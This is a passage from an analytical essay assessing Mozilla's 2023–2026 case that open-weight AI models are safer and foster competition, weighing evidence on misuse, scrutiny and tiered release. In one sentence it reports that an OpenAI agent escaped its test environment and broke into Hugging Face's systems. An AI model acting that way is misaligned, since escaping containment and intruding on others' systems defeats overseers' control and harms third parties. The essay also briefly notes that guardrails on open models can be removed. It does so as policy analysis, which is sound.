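Griffin spoke most forcefully about the concentration of the AI market. She praised the smaller events around the summit, where people could express "deep concerns" and "anger" about this concentration. She also compared AI with the early internet, whose openness she thought people now took for granted. Different companies' email systems work together, for example, but she said "that was not a certainty". She told Computer Weekly that open source was "a key ingredient in the antidote" to market concentration.

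Open models can help here because a new company can build on a downloaded model without paying for the original training, and a customer who dislikes one supplier can often find another that runs the same model. Griffin saw this as essential for countries other than the United States and China. She suggested that their governments build national models, as Greece and Spain were doing, support businesses that work in the open or contribute to open datasets, and put open-source requirements into their purchasing rules. The purchasing rules may be the most practical of these ideas, because they would give open developers paying customers and let governments use the same contracts to demand safety tests and documentation.

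Strait, who had attended the December workshop with Griffin, warned that dominant companies can profit from open source too. Large corporations had previously used open-source communities as free labour to build their own closed products. He said that making something accessible does not automatically benefit the public or weaken the major players, who have "every right to use the same open source projects". But he thought doing so could help when it gave other organisations something private companies already had.

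Another limit is that a free model still needs expensive computers to run on. Wachter stressed the world's dependence on a few cloud providers and chip makers, and Moorosi pointed out that even "public AI" might run on a private company's cloud. Griffin's wording allows for this, since she called open source an ingredient in the antidote, not the whole of it.

Even eliminating market concentration would not necessarily make AI safer. Competition might reward companies for safer products, or it might push them to cut their testing short to release a model first. A market with 20 developers of powerful open models would be less concentrated than one with three closed developers, but there could well be more misuse.

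### The change of emphasis

Safety became less prominent in Mozilla's statements during 2025. In her post *Paris AI Action Summit*, Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, still described openness as "essential" to safety and to AI in the public interest. But her evidence was mostly that politicians and funders had become more interested. She cited speeches by von der Leyen and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the launch of ROOST and of Current AI, a public-interest AI partnership with an initial $400 million. She also cited €109 billion of investment announced by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Computer Weekly described this as private investment in data centres and AI projects, and Baker gave no reason to think it would favour open ones.

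In its March submission to the White House, Mozilla emphasised competition, public computing infrastructure and American leadership. The summary mentions that open source improves security, but gives more space to costs, citing a McKinsey report in which 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI was cheaper to implement than proprietary tools. In July, Mozilla's *Open by Design* promoted a report on Britain's AI strategy by the think tank Demos. Mozilla argued that countries like Britain cannot outspend the United States or China but "can out-collaborate" them. *Open by Design* lists safer development as a benefit alongside innovation, lower costs and digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on). Neither report was independent of Mozilla's campaign, because Mozilla had supported the Demos report and collaborated on McKinsey's.

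In November, Mozilla coordinated a letter to European leaders, published as the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025). Its main theme was Europe's digital sovereignty, which the signatories said open source would strengthen in four ways. They mentioned AI safety only at the end of the fourth, saying that open source enables independent audits. They told European leaders that open source would reduce Europe's dependence on others, whereas Mozilla had told the White House that open source would lead more of the world to build on American AI. Both claims can be true, but there is some tension between them. A European hospital that downloads an American model no longer needs the American company's service, but may still rely on that company for the next version.

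The reasons for the change were partly political. Some participants in the December workshop had suggested focusing on public-interest AI because policymakers would find it easier to understand, and the organisers concluded that evidence of economic benefits was essential to their cause. Just before the summit, Surman told Tech Brew (2025) that the need for competition and open source in AI was "a bipartisan issue". OpenUK's *AI Openness Update Report* (2025) noted a wider shift in language from "open source AI" to openness and public-interest AI.

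The concern about market power was not new, however. The Joint Statement had warned that bad regulation could concentrate power, and Mozilla had worked with the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, on a report called *Stopping Big Tech Becoming Big AI*. Mozilla also kept making the safety argument, writing in its United States policy priorities for 2025 and 2026 that open-source approaches could make AI systems "safer and more transparent".

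The emphasis moved from safety towards competition. In 2023, the signatories of the Joint Statement called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety and security. Surman repeated that line when ROOST launched, but in the same month Griffin described openness as an antidote to market concentration. Her claim is easier to support, because it requires only evidence that open models help new companies compete and customers switch suppliers. Supporting the safety claim requires evidence that outsiders find faults, that developers repair them and that this prevents more harm than publication enables. The surveys Mozilla cited in 2025 could not provide that evidence, because they measured costs and adoption.

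## Mozilla's argument in 2026 and the evidence on misuse and scrutiny

Three years after Amodei told senators that a company loses control of a model once it releases it, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, answered him directly. Mozilla's main statements on open models in 2026 carry Krikorian's name or Surman's, not Griffin's.

### What cutting off access can do

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, accepted that nobody can "unrelease" an open-weight model, but questioned what the power to cut off access achieves. A company's power to do so comes from the contract for its online service, so it can cut off only its own customers, and Krikorian argued that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". He added that the laboratories releasing the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly beyond Washington's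 reach. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

Krikorian is right about the existing copies. If the United States banned the publication of weights tomorrow, everyone who had downloaded a model would still have it, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, could release another. But releasing a stronger model could still add risk. The two million models differ greatly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that even among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others. If a new model can help with an attack that no earlier open model could, the number of earlier models hardly matters.

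Krikorian's claim about customers is weaker. When the most capable model is closed, a criminal who wants its help has to become a customer, steal the model or use something less capable. The power to cut off customers is therefore useful only while the closed model can do harmful things that open models cannot. This makes his reply a claim about marginal risk, which has to be checked again whenever a more capable model appears.

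In the Artifacts interview *Open it up*, Krikorian also argued that banning the use of open models would hurt defenders. He agreed that the models can serve both attack and defence, but said a ban would not stop bad actors and would leave much of the internet "blind to it until a breach happens". He preferred to build open guardrails and detection tools, and mentioned a Mozilla.ai library that lets developers combine guardrails from several providers.

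This is a good argument against forbidding people to use models that are already public. It is a weaker argument against testing new models before release, because a company can give defenders access to a model without publishing the weights. Krikorian suggested something similar in June, when he told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that he wanted to "accelerate access to the right people under the right measures". He also admitted that open weights involve "a lot of trade-offs", and said lawyers immediately bring up child sexual abuse material when he mentions them.

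Later that month, the US government gave Krikorian a better argument against closed models when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling them for everyone. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian objected that the government had published no threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision, though he did not dispute that the models had dangerous abilities. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model this way, which protects criminals who use one as well as hospitals that depend on one.

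### "Owners, not renters"

In January, Krikorian set out a broader case about who controls AI in *Owners, not renters* (2026), Mozilla's strategy for open-source AI. People who use AI through a company's service are renters, because the company can change the terms and they cannot inspect the system. Owners run models they can examine, adapt and keep. Mozilla conceded that closed systems were winning because they were easier to use, and planned to make open ones just as convenient. It also promised funding for open-source companies and researchers, and a marketplace for licensed training data.

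Krikorian mostly has in mind here the harms a company might do to its own users, such as spying on them or recommending products that advertisers have paid for. Ownership can protect people against these, but it doesn't address what a malicious owner might do to others. Open weights aren't always enough to protect users either. A reader commented under the Artifacts interview that sponsored recommendations almost never come from the weights. They come from the instructions, search results or ranking software around the model, which the reader noted aren't revealed by publishing the weights.

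In response, Krikorian proposes paying more attention to this surrounding software, which he calls the "harness". The harness determines what information a model receives, what it remembers and which actions it can take. He told Hendrix that adding one can improve a model's performance on coding tasks by 10 to 20%. In his July article, he argued that the harness makes the actual decisions, imagining two developers who use the same open model, one to build a scam-call operation and the other a nurse-advice line.

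Governments should examine harnesses, especially those of AI agents. Mozilla reported in July that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. But in the scam example, the scammer writes the harness, so open guardrails will help the nurse-advice line without restraining the scammer.

### The letter, the alliance and the framework

In July 2026, Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of these models, had come out on 16 July and was among the most capable in the world. On 24 July, Mozilla joined other companies in signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

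Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership, but its passage on safety is more candid than the Joint Statement of 2023. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, whereas the 2023 signatories had written that public access makes technology safer.

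Microsoft and the other signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for harms that society can repair, but not for catastrophic ones, because the evidence might emerge only after release, as NTIA had recognised.

Mozilla also became an inaugural partner in a new industry group, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance formed after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its members want to find and repair software flaws with open tools. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* quotes their call to "pair openness with strong safeguards" and reports that they also want rigorous evaluation, rapid repairs and rules against malicious misuse. Griffin had said in Paris that even open source needs guardrails, and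 the alliance gave more detail on what those might be.

On 20 August, Surman returned to the question of degrees of openness in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), where he presented a journal paper that grew out of the 2024 meeting with Columbia University. The paper restates the case for treating openness as a gradient and judging the safety of whole systems. It deliberately avoids prescribing one correct level of openness, which leaves room to keep some weights private. But neither Surman's post nor the July letter specifies a test result that should prevent a release.

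### Evidence on misuse

The evidence on biological misuse gives Mozilla some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomized trial in which 153 novices did the work themselves in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Amodei had warned in July 2023 that within two to three years models might supply all the missing steps in causing biological harm. The trial tested models from the start of that period.

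With only 153 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models gave no help. The result provides little evidence about people with scientific training and none about the stronger models of late 2026. The trial also did not compare open models with closed ones, so it did not measure the marginal risk of publishing weights.

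Özcan and colleagues describe two other reports on biology, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI systems at the time could not automate the creation of a biological threat, which still took considerable expertise. But RAND, which looked mainly at advanced language models, warned that these models were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the British government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, devoted a chapter to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues write that there is broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise in a field. Those people would know more than the novices in Hong's trial.

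Guardrails are a weak defence. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, reports that almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity despite their guardrails, and that users can probably remove the guardrails of any open-weight model. The benchmark does not measure how many attacks these responses would make possible, and some of the same information may be available elsewhere.

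AI-generated sexual images are already causing harm. A brief news item in Artifacts reported that Hugging Face hosted tools that undress women and, in 6.7% of prompts, children, and that users did not have to bypass any safeguard. The item does not explain how the prompts were collected, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of how common this is. But the report is consistent with the 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues, who judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable. Mozilla's preference for acting on demonstrated harms would justify action here.

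Developers' own tests before release should help governments decide which models are dangerous, but the tests vary widely. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would test a planned open-weight model against its internal risk framework, then postponed the release, citing safety. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral, according to Özcan and colleagues, had a framework for moderating what users type but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly covered only closed models.

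Özcan and colleagues give an example of the result. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet anyone could download it. General benchmarks do not test weapons knowledge, so the scores do not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but they are a good reason to run the same risk tests on both models.

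### How far open models lag behind

A smaller gap between open and closed models changes both sides of the argument. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report put the average performance gap in July 2026 at 3%, but Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that closed models still led on reasoning and complex work by agents. A long cyberattack requires both, so the average probably understates the gap in the abilities that matter most for misuse.

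According to the same report, open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. Krikorian called this a third of "the world's AI work", which overstates it. He told Artifacts that the figure came from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. Questions typed into ChatGPT don't go through OpenRouter, so the figure reflects developers' choices more than AI use as a whole.

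In June, Krikorian argued that dangerous hacking ability was no longer confined to Anthropic's models. He cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, the difference is negligible. But both models are closed, so the comparison shows only that a second American company had the ability. He also pointed to new open models from Moonshot and Z.ai, but admitted they did not prove that open models had matched Mythos.

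That parity may come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Once an open model has them, restricting a similar closed model achieves much less, as Krikorian says. But the first release that makes those abilities public also becomes harder to defend, because people can no longer assume that open models are too weak to do serious damage.

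### What Mythos found in Firefox

Mozilla continued to make ambitious claims about scrutiny. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, wrote that anyone can inspect open-source AI, and that this transparency "can make AI safe and accountable by design". The most impressive evidence for scrutiny in 2026 came from Mozilla's own browser, but in that case a closed model was used to inspect ordinary software.

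Anthropic gave the Firefox team early access to Mythos Preview. Krikorian reports that the team then fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs the model had found. Contributors had missed these flaws even though Firefox's code had been public for decades. Krikorian told Hendrix that he couldn't count how many contributors had looked at it.

Mozilla could have achieved this result even if Firefox's code had been secret, since any software company can let Mythos inspect its own products. Openness matters more when outsiders examine a project without an invitation from its owner. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of those flaws (about 6%) had been patched. The 97 patches cannot include all of the Firefox repairs, since there were 271 of those.

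Krikorian cautions that most of the flaws were not working exploits. He says the main shortage is of people who can assess reports and write fixes. That shortage weakens his claim that openness has "consistently favored defenders" because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. He told Hendrix that two people had maintained OpenSSL, the encryption software whose Heartbleed flaw shook confidence in the internet's security. If attackers get a model like Mythos before such projects can fix their code, the low number of patches becomes dangerous. Delaying the release of such a model's weights by a few months could then be very useful. Krikorian himself accepts that export controls can gain time and that this is "worth something", though he denies that it amounts to safety.

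The Firefox case is therefore good evidence for giving defenders powerful models. It gives no evidence that publishing an AI model's weights makes the model safer, because Mythos read source code, where faults are far easier to find and fix than in weights.

Research on fine-tuning provides more direct evidence for open weights. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model, and that standard tests often miss the change. Outsiders can study this most thoroughly when they have the weights, because they can compare the model before and after each round of training.

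The break-in at Hugging Face also supports Mozilla's argument. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that closed AI tools prevented a full investigation, and that the alliance cited this as a reason for defenders to have open models. Investigators can run an open model on their own computers, where its developer cannot refuse their requests. Many investigations may not need a model stronger than those already public.

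### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a way to keep many of these benefits without publishing every model. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would agree on dangerous thresholds and test models against specific threats. A developer would have to show that a release was sufficiently safe before making it. The amount of access would then depend on the results:

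- most models could remain open for anyone to download;
- verified researchers could download a model that exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value;
- other researchers could experiment with a model in a controlled environment without getting the weights;
- some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

They compare the second arrangement to UK Biobank, which gives trusted researchers access to sensitive health data under security rules. They also want more research into safeguards that survive changes to the weights, though they describe existing techniques as early-stage.

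This has much in common with Mozilla's position. In 2024 Mozilla asked American regulators to describe "gradients of access", and Surman's August post likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private until the developer had shown that release was safe, whereas the signatories of the July letter would keep publishing until someone had shown a real harm. Mozilla's approach is clearly better for a small model that summarises documents, since the burden of a long safety review would outweigh its benefits. But if a model might help people make biological weapons, there is a strong case for testing it first, because release cannot be undone.

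Tiered release also has problems. Developers could give access only to friendly researchers, a weakness Seger and colleagues had acknowledged in similar schemes. A public body could choose the researchers instead, but any of them might leak the weights. A developer in another country could also publish a similar model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety institutes have different priorities and that the system would need international cooperation.

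Supporters of openness nevertheless have their own reason to want such tests. The Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and colleagues work, later warned in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that a single serious incident of misuse could lead governments to restrict open models much more broadly. It compared this to nuclear power, where accidents changed public acceptance and regulation for decades.
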